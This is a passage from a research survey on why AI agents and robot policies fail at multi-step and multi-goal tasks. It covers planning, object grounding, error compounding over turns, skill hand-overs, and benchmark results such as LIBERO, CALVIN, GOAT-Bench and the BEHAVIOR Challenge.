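| TextCraft, depth 3 | 82.5% | 61.0% | 50.4% | 71.5% |
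| TextCraft, depth 4 | 45.5% | 36.4% | 15.2% | 36.4% |
| ALFWorld | 33.8% | 44.3% | 58.2% | 56.7% |

ReAct's success rate halved between depths 2 and 4. Part of this drop occurs because deeper recipes take more steps, which give the agent more chances to fail. ReAct's successful runs averaged 7.4 actions at depth 2, 16.0 at depth 3 and 23.4 at depth 4. If each action carried the same risk of failure as at depth 2, success would be about 88 percent at depth 3 and 83 percent at depth 4. Actual success was slightly below that estimate at depth 3 and far below it at depth 4. This suggests that a deep recipe is harder to plan as well as longer to carry out. Gharzeddine and Saab observed agents skipping ingredients, crafting them in the wrong order, and repeatedly trying to get items they could not obtain directly.

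The evidence for depth 4 is weak because it comes from only 11 tasks. The action counts also come only from successful runs, which probably had shorter recipes than the failures. Running out of actions is a less likely cause, since the action limit rose with depth from 30 to 50 to 100.

Gharzeddine and Saab deliberately chose a weak model because stronger ones score so close to the maximum that they leave little room to measure the effect of a different planning method. These results therefore don't show what the best models can do.

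### Choosing which goal to pursue next

Letting the agent choose its next subtask freely raised its success in ALFWorld by up to 24 percentage points over ReAct, but lowered it at every depth of TextCraft. TextCraft's recipes fix the order of subtasks, so once the agent knows that order, reconsidering it mostly creates chances for mistakes. In ALFWorld, the agent doesn't know where things are, so an order that was sensible at the start may need to change after the agent opens an empty drawer. A version that could only move forward through its subtasks gained about 10 points over ReAct in ALFWorld, and being able to return to earlier subtasks added another 12 to 14.

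Successful runs in ALFWorld also took more actions with free choice (about 30) than with ReAct (13), not counting the calls that choose the next subtask. This is probably partly because the more flexible agents completed harder tasks that ReAct failed.

Gharzeddine and Saab also tested how much the agent's choice of subtask matters. At the end of each stretch of work, they overrode the choice half the time and sent the agent to a random subtask. In ALFWorld, the task-specific version's success rate fell from 58 percent to roughly 50 percent (about 87 percent of the original), still well above ReAct's. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from being able to go back and try again, or from reviewing progress regularly, and less from picking the right subtask each time.

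In TextCraft at depth 3, the task-specific version kept only 34 percent of its success under random interference, while the general version kept 94 percent. Gharzeddine and Saab suggest that rules written for one task break easily when the agent leaves the expected route.

Training can also improve how an agent chooses goals. Park and Kwon (2026), in *Multi²*, trained one copy of a small language model to propose the next subgoal by imitating examples. They trained another copy to carry out each subgoal, using recorded runs and then practice in the game. The first copy proposes a new subgoal once the second has achieved the current one. The table gives success rates on TextCraft:

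| Base model | ReAct | Best earlier method | Multi² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 3B | 3.0% | 21.0% | 28.5% |
| Mistral, 7B | 23.0% | 30.2% | 44.5% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 9.0% | 11.0% | 35.6% |

These gains come from both better subgoals and better execution. To separate the two, Park and Kwon ran further tests on ScienceWorld, a text game of simple science tasks. The version with separate subgoals had a clearly higher median score than a single model that chose actions directly, so the subgoals helped. But when they swapped the training methods, using reinforcement learning for the planner and imitation for the executor, the resulting version did worst of all. Good subgoals evidently aren't much use unless the executor can recover from its own mistakes.

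The choice of model may matter more than either. ReAct succeeded on 3 to 23 percent of TextCraft tasks with these small models, and on 83 percent with GPT-4o-mini, even at depth 3. The two papers may use different TextCraft tasks, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

### Replacing the planner

Researchers can test planning more directly by giving an agent a correct plan and measuring how much its success improves. Two experiments described earlier come close to this. CrafterDojo tested an agent with a separate planner, UI-NEXUS tested agents on phone instructions split by hand, and success rose in both.

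If the agent succeeds with the new plan, it was able to carry out the steps, and it had failed because it lacked something the plan supplied. What it lacked may not have been planning, because the person who split the phone instructions also did some of the agent's reading and record-keeping. To isolate planning, researchers would have to give both versions of the agent the same correctly interpreted list of goals and the same record of progress, and change only the choice and order of the steps.

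If the agent still fails, the plan may have been in a form it couldn't use. For example, the CrafText policy trained on GPT-4's plans might do badly with a correct plan from another source.

The size of the improvement also depends on how good the rest of the agent is. Suppose an agent makes a correct plan 60 percent of the time and carries out a correct plan 50 percent of the time, so it succeeds 30 percent of the time. Supplying a correct plan raises success to 50 percent, a gain of 20 points. If execution were already perfect, success would start at 60 percent and supplying a correct plan would add 40 points. Planning therefore accounts for either 20 or 40 points of the 70-point shortfall, depending on whether planning or execution is fixed first. Testing all four combinations of ordinary and perfect planning and execution would show both effects.

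Gharzeddine and Saab made a partial comparison of this kind by using the stronger GPT-5 mini for some roles and GPT-4o-mini for others. On the longer tasks, the largest gains often came from using the stronger model to carry out subtasks and choose the next one, rather than to draw up the subtasks at the start. This fits their ALFWorld results. A plan written before the agent has looked around can't specify which cupboard contains the mug, so the agent has to keep planning as it acts.

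## Linking the words to things in the world

Suppose a household robot has to "put the red cup in the sink, then bring me the blue bowl". Even with a correct plan, it has to link each phrase to a particular thing in the house. It must decide which object "the red cup" refers to, then locate that object precisely enough to reach it. It also has to notice states that matter, such as whether the cup is full or a cupboard door is shut. Finally, it has to recognise when it has reached the goal, for example by checking that the cup is in the sink and not on the edge.

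A second goal makes all of this harder. The instruction refers to three things, and an agent that identifies each correctly 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, gets all three right only 86 percent of the time. The agent also has to tell apart a larger number of similar objects, and if it passes the bowl while looking for the cup, it should remember where the bowl was.

An agent can also attach colours and other attributes to the wrong object. In a kitchen with a red cup, a blue cup, a red bowl and a blue bowl, "Put the blue cup in the sink, then bring me the red bowl" has the same words as the original instruction but refers to different objects. An agent that registers the words but not which colour goes with which noun will do the same thing for both instructions, so it can carry out at most one of them correctly. The gSCAN network that failed to find red squares had a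 related problem, because it had learned both words but had never had to combine them.

### Finding a series of targets in a house

*GOAT-Bench* (Khanna, Ramrakhya and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that look for 5 to 10 targets, one after another, in a simulated copy of a real house. A target can be a category name such as "couch", a description of one particular object, or a photograph of it. For each target, the agent has 500 actions to stop within a metre of it. The agent then gets the next target, whether or not it found the last one. It therefore doesn't have to interpret or plan a sequence, and the success rate is the share of individual targets it finds.

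*AnyGoal* (James, Fernando and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer agent on this benchmark. The agent uses a model that processes both images and text to choose which unexplored area to visit next. A single agent found 54 percent of targets given as category names, 37 percent given as photographs and 35 percent given as descriptions. Names are probably easier because any couch will do, while a description or photograph refers to a particular one. Khanna and colleagues had found that CLIP, a widely used model for matching images with text, often misses the details and spatial relations that distinguish one couch from another.

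The single agent found 42 percent of its targets overall. If one instruction named five targets and the searches succeeded independently, the agent would find all five about 1 percent of the time.

James and colleagues analysed failures in a version with two agents searching together. With the default detector, SAM3, 80 percent of the failures were stops in the wrong place. With a weaker detector, YOLO-World, the figure was 58 percent:

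| Detector | Targets found | Stopped in the wrong place | Ran out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM3 | 1,412 | 1,008 | 249 |
| YOLO-World | 1,134 | 884 | 649 |

With the better detector, 400 fewer searches ran out of steps, but agents made 124 more wrong stops. James and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty has moved from finding a candidate to checking that it is the right one. However, a stop also counts as wrong if the agent finds the right couch but stops too far from it, and the program sometimes let an agent stop when it had no estimate of the target's distance. In *StopWatch* (2026), which tests searches for a single target, correcting only the agent's distance estimates raised success from about 70 to 79 percent.

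Success rates in GOAT-Bench don't fall as an agent works through the sequence of targets. Modular GOAT, an agent that maps the objects it sees, kept a roughly level success rate, and its routes became more efficient over the first three targets. A policy trained end to end by reinforcement learning improved from 11 to 20 percent. These results differ from those for a chain of dependent goals because a failed search doesn't block the next one, and the agent knows more of the house by the time it gets a later target.

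### Robots that act on the scene instead of the instruction

In a house, the agent may never find its target. Tests with robot arms remove most of that difficulty, since the objects are usually in plain view on a table. The most common benchmark is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove. Vision-language-action models now succeed at well over 90 percent of them, but several studies show that much of this success doesn't depend on the instruction.

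Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, gave two such models, OpenVLA-OFT and π<sub>0.5</sub>, the usual camera images with no instruction at all:

| LIBERO tasks | OpenVLA-OFT, with instruction | OpenVLA-OFT, without | π<sub>0.5</sub>, with instruction | π<sub>0.5</sub>, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98% | 83% | 99% | 68% |
| Object | 98% | 98% | 98% | 57% |
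| Goal | 98% | 10% | 98% | 10% |
| Long | 95% | 85% | 92% | 72% |

The pattern arises because the Goal set's ten tasks all take place in the same scene, so the image doesn't reveal which one the robot should do. A policy that always does the same task succeeds 10 percent of the time. In the other sets, including the multi-step Long tasks, the scene usually reveals the task. A high score on the Long tasks is therefore poor evidence that a policy can follow a combined instruction.

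Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, also found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object tasks with a blank instruction as with the original one. Its performance dropped sharply only on the Long tasks. They suggest that long tasks force the model to use the instruction. Fang and colleagues' results don't support this, and the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

Rewording an instruction doesn't reveal whether a policy ignores it, because a policy that ignores the original words will also ignore the new ones. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a recent model that succeeded on 84 percent of LIBERO-Plus tasks with reworded instructions, but warns that such results don't show that a model understands language. A better test is to request a different task in the same scene. When Fei and colleagues changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", success fell almost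 to zero, and the robots often still reached for the soup.

Fang and colleagues measured both behaviours on 50 new tasks in familiar scenes. OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new task 0.4 percent of the time and the scene's original task 79 percent. For π<sub>0.5</sub>, the figures were 13 and 61 percent. On one group of these tasks, removing the familiar object from the table raised the average success rate of three models from 20 to 40 percent. The familiar object had evidently kept the models from doing some new tasks they were capable of.

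Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, broke such failures down by the part of the instruction that changed. π<sub>0.5</sub> succeeded on 94 percent of the original LIBERO tasks and 21 percent of 59 new ones in the same scenes:

| Change to the instruction | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Opening or closing a drawer instead | "open drawer" for "put bowl" | 32% |
| Different object | "ramekin" for "bowl" | 29% |
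| Different landmark | the bowl to the right of the plate, not of the ramekin | 11% |
| Different destination | "on stove" for "on plate" | 0% |

The landmark test is the closest of these to the swapped colours in the kitchen, because the robot has to link a description to one of two similar bowls, but it covers only five tasks. The zero result for new destinations comes from 13 tasks and 260 attempts, and suggests that a robot can get one phrase right and still get the next one wrong, even within a single goal.

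### Why single-goal scores hide this

Hou and Zhao point out that if a scene permits *k* tasks and the test uses each equally often, a policy that ignores the instruction can succeed at most 1/*k* of the time. When every scene has only one task, the policy can score 100 percent. With ten possible goals, the limit is 10 percent. If each instruction asks for two of those ten goals in a set order, there are 90 possible instructions and the limit is about 1 percent.

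Training does little to make the policy link words to things. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained and tested without instructions averaged 44.6 percent on 24 simulated tasks, while the same kind of model with instructions averaged 47.8 percent. When Hou and Zhao trained π<sub>0.5</sub> on a single new task, it succeeded 90 percent of the time, but it could do so by memorising the movement. When they trained it on five new tasks and one original LIBERO task, it averaged 28 percent on the new ones. Adding the other original tasks to the training reduced the average on the new tasks to 4 percent.

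The same habit affects combinations. According to *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026), a policy may repeat a combination from its demonstrations when the instruction asks for a new one in a similar scene. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a robot that could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when one instruction asked for both, repeating fragments of movements from its training instead. This is only one example, and the failure could also have come from planning or from switching between goals. But Zhou and colleagues also saw a robot carry out nearly its usual movement when the instruction was "xxx", and reach for a bottle of salad dressing that was no longer there.

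### Do the policies really ignore language?

Some of the lowest scores may come from a software problem. LIBERO-PRO includes tasks with a new goal in a familiar scene, and π<sub>0.5</sub> scored about 1 percent on them on the public leaderboard. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) points out that common test programs take the instruction from the name of the task file, which still contains the old goal. The robot is then given the old goal but scored on the new one. The paper cites an independent test in which π<sub>0.5</sub> rose from 4 to 26 percent when it received the correct instruction. Nobody knows which leaderboard scores this problem affects. Even the corrected 26 percent is close to Hou and Zhao's 21 percent and far below the scores on the original tasks.

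Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, show that some policies respond to an instruction without reaching for the object it names. They asked six models for a different object in a familiar scene and recorded where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT and two others went to the place where the scene's original task had always started. π<sub>0.5</sub> and two related models usually went to where the requested object had stood during training, although it had since been moved. In these three models, the instruction changed the robot's behaviour mostly by selecting a remembered place.

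Zhang and colleagues then examined π<sub>0.5</sub> in scenes where the object had moved. Inside the network, the object's name was linked to its new position in the image, yet the arm reached the object in only 29 of 200 episodes. The instruction can influence the arm through the image, where the name helps to locate the object, or directly from the words to the movements. The arm never reached the object when the researchers blocked the image route, but it did in 64 episodes when they blocked the direct route. So π<sub>0.5</sub> can link a name to an object it sees, but a remembered movement often overrides that link. A method that strengthens the image route and weakens the direct one raised task success on moved objects from 17 to 41 percent, without retraining.

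### Giving the agent perfect perception

Researchers can measure the cost of perception errors by giving an agent the true identities or positions of objects. *PRISM* (2026) does this for simulated tasks, some with several subgoals. An agent using GPT-5.2 succeeded 74 percent of the time with true lists of the objects in view, and 62 percent when another model identified them from the image. The next table compares this with two navigation tests. The last column shows the share of failures that disappeared with the true information:

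| Test | Task | Agent's own perception | True information | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *StopWatch* | find one target | 70% | 92% | 72% |
| Khanna and colleagues | find 5–10 targets, scored separately | 25% | 54% | 39% |
| *PRISM* | tasks with one or more subgoals | 62% | 74% | 32% |

Giving agents perfect perception removed most failures in tests with a single target, but only about a third in tests with several goals. The agents and worlds differed too much between tests to conclude that the number of goals caused this gap. Still, agents in the last two tests kept failing for reasons other than seeing the wrong thing.

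PRISM also shows that the type of error matters. Randomly hiding 40 percent of the objects in view lowered success to 64 percent, a slightly smaller drop than the real model's mistakes caused. An object hidden at random will probably appear the next time the agent looks, but a model that mistakes a jug for a vase is likely to do so every time. Hiding objects lowered success most on long tasks, where missing an object for one subgoal can affect the next.

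An older experiment also suggests that perfect perception isn't enough. In *MultiON* (Wani, Patel and colleagues, 2020), an agent visits coloured cylinders in a set order and declares each one found. The cylinders differ only in colour, and a single false declaration ends the episode. One agent received a complete map with the true position of every cylinder. Wani and colleagues found that performance dropped sharply as tasks became more complex, and even agents with true maps did relatively poorly. Some drop is expected because success rates multiply, so this result alone doesn't show a gap against the product baseline. The limit of 2,500 steps per episode and the amount of training also stayed the same however many cylinders an agent had to find.

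Text descriptions can replace images in a similar way. *RoboAgent* (2026) reports that household planning tasks were easier in text, where the agent can identify an object by checking whether its name is on a list. By contrast, *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (Peng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) found that accurate descriptions of the view did not make a significant difference to agents that had to move through rooms in small steps, but help with planning and navigation did. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and o3, already described scenes fairly well, so they had less to gain from better descriptions.

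Accurate positions don't solve the problem for robot arms either. Singh and Kanjilal built a policy that receives a list of the objects on the table and their positions, usually accurate to within 3 millimetres. When they shuffled the positions in the list but left the camera images unchanged, success on the Object tasks fell from 97 to 22 percent, so the policy does rely on the list. With the correct list, it succeeded on 96 percent of the LIBERO-PRO tasks that asked for a different object, but on only 20 percent of the changed Goal tasks. Knowing the positions probably helps most when the instruction changes only which object to pick up.

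### Was it a grounding error at all?

Many failures that look like grounding errors may come from memory or search. An agent that never enters the kitchen can't recognise the bowl there, and one that forgets the kitchen has to search for it again. MineExplorer's many navigation failures could include both. A recording of what the agent saw, together with the labels it gave to objects, can help separate the causes:

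| What the recording shows | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The target never came into view | search |
| The target was in view but the agent didn't label it | recognition |
| The agent labelled the target, then looked for it elsewhere | memory |
| The agent stopped beside a similar object | confusing two objects |

These signs aren't conclusive, because an agent that can't find its target may stop at something similar. But in AnyGoal, half of the wrong stops came in the first 41 steps of a possible 500, so in those cases the agent hadn't searched for long.

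Changing one ability at a time gives stronger evidence. When Khanna and colleagues wiped Modular GOAT's map after every target, its success rate fell by about 5 percentage points and its score for efficient routes fell by nearly half. Giving it the true object labels raised success by about 30 points. Recognition therefore seems to have limited this agent more than memory did, although correct labels also improve the map that serves as its memory.

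*MANSION* (2026) found that better vision helped agents identify and fetch objects, while memory stopped them from searching the same places again. The study ran only ten trials per setting, so it is weak evidence about whether vision or memory matters more. Every method failed in the four-storey building.

Wani and colleagues' design can separate the effects of search and recognition. Besides the agent with a complete map, they tested one whose map shows true labels only for places it has already seen. The difference between these two agents measures how much having to search lowers performance. Comparing the second agent with one that has to build its own map measures how much performance drops when the agent must also recognise objects and record them correctly.

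Search and forgetting are much less likely to explain the robot arms' failures. In Fang and colleagues' tests, the requested object was on the same table as the familiar object, and the robot usually reached for the familiar one.

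## Carrying out the plan and moving from one goal to the next

An agent that has understood its instruction, chosen a good plan and found the right objects can still fail while carrying out the plan. It can make a mistake on a single step, lose track of its progress, or finish one goal in a way that makes the next one harder. The first two problems are easiest to study in text tasks, because researchers can give the model the whole plan and every fact it needs.

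### A running sum with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues did this with simple addition. The model gets a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, it receives one word, adds that word's number to a running total, and reports the total. If the first two words are "alone" (46) and "fault" (−19), the correct answers are 46 and 27.

Nearly every model got the first turn right almost every time without writing out any reasoning. But Qwen3-32B, the best open model in this test, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The horizon formula gives the same result for a constant accuracy of about 95 percent per turn.

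Even within one small step of the task, combining two operations was harder than doing either one alone. Models that only had to look up numbers, or only had to add two numbers, stayed nearly perfect over long runs. When they had to add a given number to a running total, their accuracy declined slowly. When they also had to look up the number, it declined much faster.

### How early mistakes affect later steps

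An early mistake can lower later accuracy because the model carries the wrong value forward, or because the mistake in its context makes new ones more likely. To measure only new mistakes, Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its last reported total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the runs went on.

The cause could have been the growing length of the conversation or the errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, most models did somewhat worse than on the first turn, which is the effect of length. The more errors the history contained, the further accuracy fell. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but errors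 lowered their accuracy too. The likely reason is that language models learn to continue the pattern of a text, and after many wrong answers, another wrong answer fits that pattern. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) similarly found, after editing the beginnings of long written answers, that errors and length each lowered the accuracy of what followed.

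Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering didn't show this effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 didn't fall, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer to the earlier answers, which may be why the errors did no harm. Gemma models without this training were still less accurate after past errors, even when they reasoned step by step. Telling models to recheck their totals had mixed results, because the rechecking filled up the context and contained its own mistakes. Showing the model only its last few turns helped a lot, but only because the latest total contains everything it needs. An agent with several goals can't safely discard its history like this.

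Reasoning may not protect models from earlier errors in every kind of task. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models failed attempts at reasoning problems, and performance dropped by 10 to 20 percent. The new solutions tended to repeat the structure of the old errors, and performance still dropped when a model had correctly recognised the attempts as wrong. A failed attempt at the same problem is probably harder to ignore than a wrong total from an earlier turn.

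The other kind of harm, carrying a wrong value forward, is easy to produce. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a list of 400 records without reasoning and number each one. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one of its answers to make the count 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message stated the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in every run.

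Both kinds of harm seem to be common in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of language-model agents and judged that the agents had repeated or built on earlier mistakes in about 48 percent of the failures in ALFWorld, 33 percent in WebShop (a shopping test) and 20 percent in GAIA (a set of questions for AI assistants). These are rough estimates, because it is often unclear which step in such a task was wrong. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), where models analyse data over many turns, the most common type of long-horizon error was a turn that was correct in itself but used a wrong earlier result.

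### How long an exact run can get

Sinha and colleagues also gave models lists of words in a single turn and measured the longest list each model could sum correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Without reasoning, even the largest models managed no more than six words. Among 2025 models using reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

A newer test requires exact execution over many separate actions. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 32-character code. A full run required 196 tool calls in a fixed order. The tools did the arithmetic, while the model had to pass four large numbers correctly from each call to the next. Of the 34 runs that produced a code, 21 (62 percent) were correct, which is equivalent to about 99.75 percent accuracy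 per call. Another 71 runs never produced a code, though some were development runs that the researchers stopped. Nearly half of the 71 ended within the first 24 calls, so stopping early or getting stuck in a loop was a bigger problem than copying a number wrongly.

In the MD5 task, success fell sharply when the model no longer received its own earlier reasoning. The reasoning models did well without it in the running sum, probably because each answer there contains the whole state of the task, while MD5 spreads the state over several calls.

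*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) avoided long histories. It split the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, into single moves and gave each one to a fresh model call. Several calls voted on each move until one answer was far enough ahead, and a program discarded answers that showed signs of trouble. The system finished without an error. Voting had helped only slightly in the running sum, perhaps because all the calls there were given the same earlier mistakes. However, a call that is given only one move can't detect an earlier mistake. *LEAD* (2026), which also supplies the strategy in the prompt, includes some of the surrounding steps and looks a few moves ahead to catch errors.

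These results show that language models can carry out very long plans when each step has one exact answer and a program keeps the record. In physical tasks, the state of the world after a step is rarely so clear.

### Skills that work alone and fail in sequence

Engineers usually train a robot skill on recordings that start from a tidy state. Recordings of picking up a can, for example, begin with the robot facing the can at a comfortable distance. In a longer task, the robot starts from wherever its previous skill left it. It may be standing slightly too far away, or the door it just opened may hide the can from its camera. The next skill then can't begin, even though the previous one met its success criterion. Researchers call this a hand-over or handoff failure.

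Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, measured the problem in BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulation of household tasks. They trained versions of the π<sub>0.5</sub> model on separate skills and tested each one from the starting states in human demonstrations:

| Skill | Successes alone |
|---|---|
| Open a door | 7 of 7 |
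| Put something on a surface | 6 of 6 |
| Pick something up | 28 of 29 |
| Turn on a switch | 7 of 8 |
| Put something in a container | 11 of 13 |
| Move to a place | 27 of 35 |
| Close a door | 4 of 6 |

An agent then called the same skills one after another to do ten household tasks, with three attempts at each. It checked the camera images after every 200 simulator steps and could retry a skill or change its plan, but it almost never finished a task.

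The two results use different success criteria. A vision-language model judged single skills from the images, and people reviewed its decisions. The simulator checked the final state for whole tasks, which can be stricter. In one case, the robot completed every step for turning on a radio, but the simulator didn't register the radio as on.

A better comparison uses the share of planned steps completed, which a person judged from video. That share averaged 19.5 percent and ranged from 50 percent for the radio to zero for hiding Easter eggs. When tested separately, the skills succeeded in 90 of 104 trials, or 87 percent. If every step in the ten plans had succeeded that often and each attempt had ended at its first failure, the robot would have completed about 45 percent of the steps. It completed less than half that, although it could retry. The estimate ignores differences between skills,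 and the sample is small, but failures of individual skills, compounded over a plan, evidently don't explain the whole loss.

Rui and colleagues sorted the failures into three causes: the robot couldn't find or identify its target, it couldn't carry out the movement, or it wasn't in a suitable position for the next skill. Movement failures were the most common. The robot usually used its whole step budget trying to reach a good position rather than rushing ahead from a bad one. When the researchers required it to be within arm's reach of an object before trying to grasp it, the robot made 25 more attempts to reposition itself and completed the radio task, but most of the other failures remained.

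### Five tasks in a row on CALVIN

CALVIN, an older benchmark for robot arms, measures how well a policy moves from one short task to the next. The arm works at a simulated table with blocks, a drawer and switches. It gets each new instruction only after completing the previous one, so it doesn't have to split up a long instruction or remember several goals. A full test has 1,000 chains of five tasks. The usual score is the average number of tasks completed in a row, which equals the sum of the success rates at the five positions.

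*EmbodiedSkills* (2026) reports an average of 4.52 out of 5, among the highest recent results. The last column is calculated from its counts:

| Position in the chain | Chains that got this far and succeeded | Success on this task, given the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 96.3% | 96.8% |
| 3 | 91.7% | 95.2% |
| 4 | 86.8% | 94.7% |
| 5 | 77.9% | 89.7% |

If every task had gone as well as the first, the robot would have completed 97.5 percent of the chains. It actually completed 78 percent, and the success rate fell at every position. This fits the hand-over explanation, since the table gets further from its starting state with each task. Later positions may also contain harder tasks, because some become possible only after others. For example, a block has to be in the drawer before the robot can take it out.

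A weaker policy shows no such pattern. The policy that *RoboSeed* tested on CALVIN completed the first task in 88.9 percent of chains and all five in 57.1 percent. If every task had an independent 88.9 percent chance of success, the policy would complete all five in 55.5 percent of chains, slightly less than the actual result. The policy probably failed certain tasks wherever they came in the chain, which would hide any added difficulty in moving from one task to the next.

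Improvements to a policy tend to have the largest effect on the last tasks in a chain. *EquiVLA* (2026) changed an existing model so that it responds consistently when the scene is rotated. The model's average rose from 3.45 to 4.03 tasks per chain, and the share of chains it completed rose from 48.5 to 64.3 percent. Small gains on each task multiply along a chain and could produce this pattern on their own, so the result doesn't show that the change made it easier to move from one task to the next.

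CALVIN scores from different papers are often not comparable. The benchmark has four versions of the table, A to D. EquiVLA was trained on all four and tested on D. According to *Variational Cognitive Memory Abstraction for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), researchers generally consider it much harder to train on A, B and C and then test on D, where the layout and the objects look different.

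### Whole household tasks in the BEHAVIOR Challenge

CALVIN's best scores leave limited room for improvement. Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2026) is much harder, with 100 complete household tasks in seven simulated homes. The robot must move between rooms and use both arms, and a person controlling it averages about six minutes per task. Besides full success, the challenge reports a Q-score, a form of milestone rate that Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* defines as the share of a task's subgoals that the robot completes.

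He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, list the official results on hidden test cases:

| Entry | Tasks | Full success | Q-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner | 50 | 12.4% | 0.260 |
| 2026 winner | 100 | 48.2% | 0.683 |
| 2026 second place | 100 | 41.2% | 0.615 |
| 2026 third place | 100 | 39.6% | 0.596 |
| 2026 sixth place | 100 | 28.9% | 0.484 |

Systems did improve, although the two years used different sets of tasks. On the 50 tasks from 2025, the second-placed system, by He and colleagues, succeeded in 38 percent of public test cases, compared with 11 percent for the 2025 winner, even though it had less time for each case.

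Part of their improvement came from helping the robot identify which task it was doing and how far it had got. A kitchen can look the same before and after the robot has wiped the counter, so the current image isn't always enough to determine the next step. As many as 17 of the tasks also start in the same kitchen, so He and colleagues divided the tasks into 17 groups, with no two tasks in a group starting in the same room, and trained a small add-on to the model for each group. Success rose from 21 to 27 percent. Estimating the stage of the task from recent images instead of elapsed time accounted for less than 2 points of this. On 24 tasks where the current skill is a good guide to the stage, using the skill to determine the stage raised success from 52.5 to 56.3 percent.

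Their full system reached 41 percent after further changes, including separate add-ons for picking up, placing, opening and closing. The team also tested many configurations, and 79.5 percent of the public cases were solved at some point by at least one of them. This suggests that in many of the failures, the policies were able to do the task, but no single configuration did it reliably.

A general model can also control the robot directly, but this takes a lot of time and computation. He et al. cite a SenseNova system in which GPT-6 Astra completed 37 percent of the 100 tasks, with one attempt at each. Preparation and execution took more than 400 minutes and 70 million tokens per task.

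None of these results is a composition gap, because the challenge doesn't test the parts of each task separately.

### Interrupted goals and standing rules

Unlike the tests described so far, *MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) lets the goals change partway through the task. The user may say "Stop X, do Y, and continue X later", or give a rule early on, such as where to store a certain kind of object, and rely on it much later. The agent reads text descriptions of the scene and chooses skills such as "take" and "put" for one to three simulated robots, and a program carries out those skills. The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether the agent keeps track of its goals, although some versions also make skills fail or hide objects at random.

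Each of the 99 basic tasks requires between 10 and 90 successful skills. Bernat and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 262,000 examples of correct decisions. It succeeded on 73 percent of the shortest tasks and 22 percent of the longest. If the risk of failure were the same for every skill, it would have succeeded on about 14 percent of the longest tasks, so it did no worse than a constant risk predicts. However, tasks of different kinds are mixed together in the length groups, which could hide a rising failure rate per skill.

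Going from one robot to several affected models very differently. These are the success rates on tasks without interruptions or other disturbances:

| Model | One robot | Two or three robots |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on the benchmark | 67.6% | 11.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.8% | 0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol scored no lower with several robots than with one, while the small model, which was almost as good with one robot, failed nearly every task with several. The comparison involves different tasks and only 34 or 35 episodes per cell, but the small model's 56-point drop is far too large to be chance. Keeping several robots' assignments in order is evidently a separate ability, and training on single-robot scores can't confirm that a model has it.

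Resuming interrupted work remained hard even for GPT-6.1 Sol. In tasks with several robots, it completed 12 of the 21 pieces of work it had to resume. The small model completed none of 12, and in 22 of 27 interruptions it cancelled or reassigned the wrong robot. Across models, more than 60 percent of failures ended with the agent replying to the user when it should have acted or making no further progress. In many of these failures, the agent had probably lost track of a goal, for example when it reported that it was done while a suspended task was still open.

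### Checking each step and trying again

If steps sometimes fail, an agent can check the result of each one and repeat it when necessary. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, calculate how much this helps. Suppose a step succeeds with probability *p*, a checker judges the result correctly with probability α, and the robot makes up to *k* attempts. It tries again whenever the checker reports a failure, which happens with probability *r*. The chance that the step ends in a real success is

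$$p^{*}=p\,\alpha\,\frac{1-r^{k}}{1-r},\qquad r=p(1-\alpha)+(1-p)\alpha$$

If *p* = 0.8 and α = 0.93, a single attempt both succeeds and passes the check 74.4 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.93), and the robot tries again 24.2 percent of the time. In the remaining 1.4 percent, the checker accepts a failure. With up to five attempts, *p*<sup>*</sup> is 98 percent. For a task with five steps, this raises success from 33 percent without checks to 91 percent. Most of the gain comes from the first few attempts, since two attempts per step give 67 percent and three give 85 percent. A checker that guesses at random does not improve success, however many attempts it allows.

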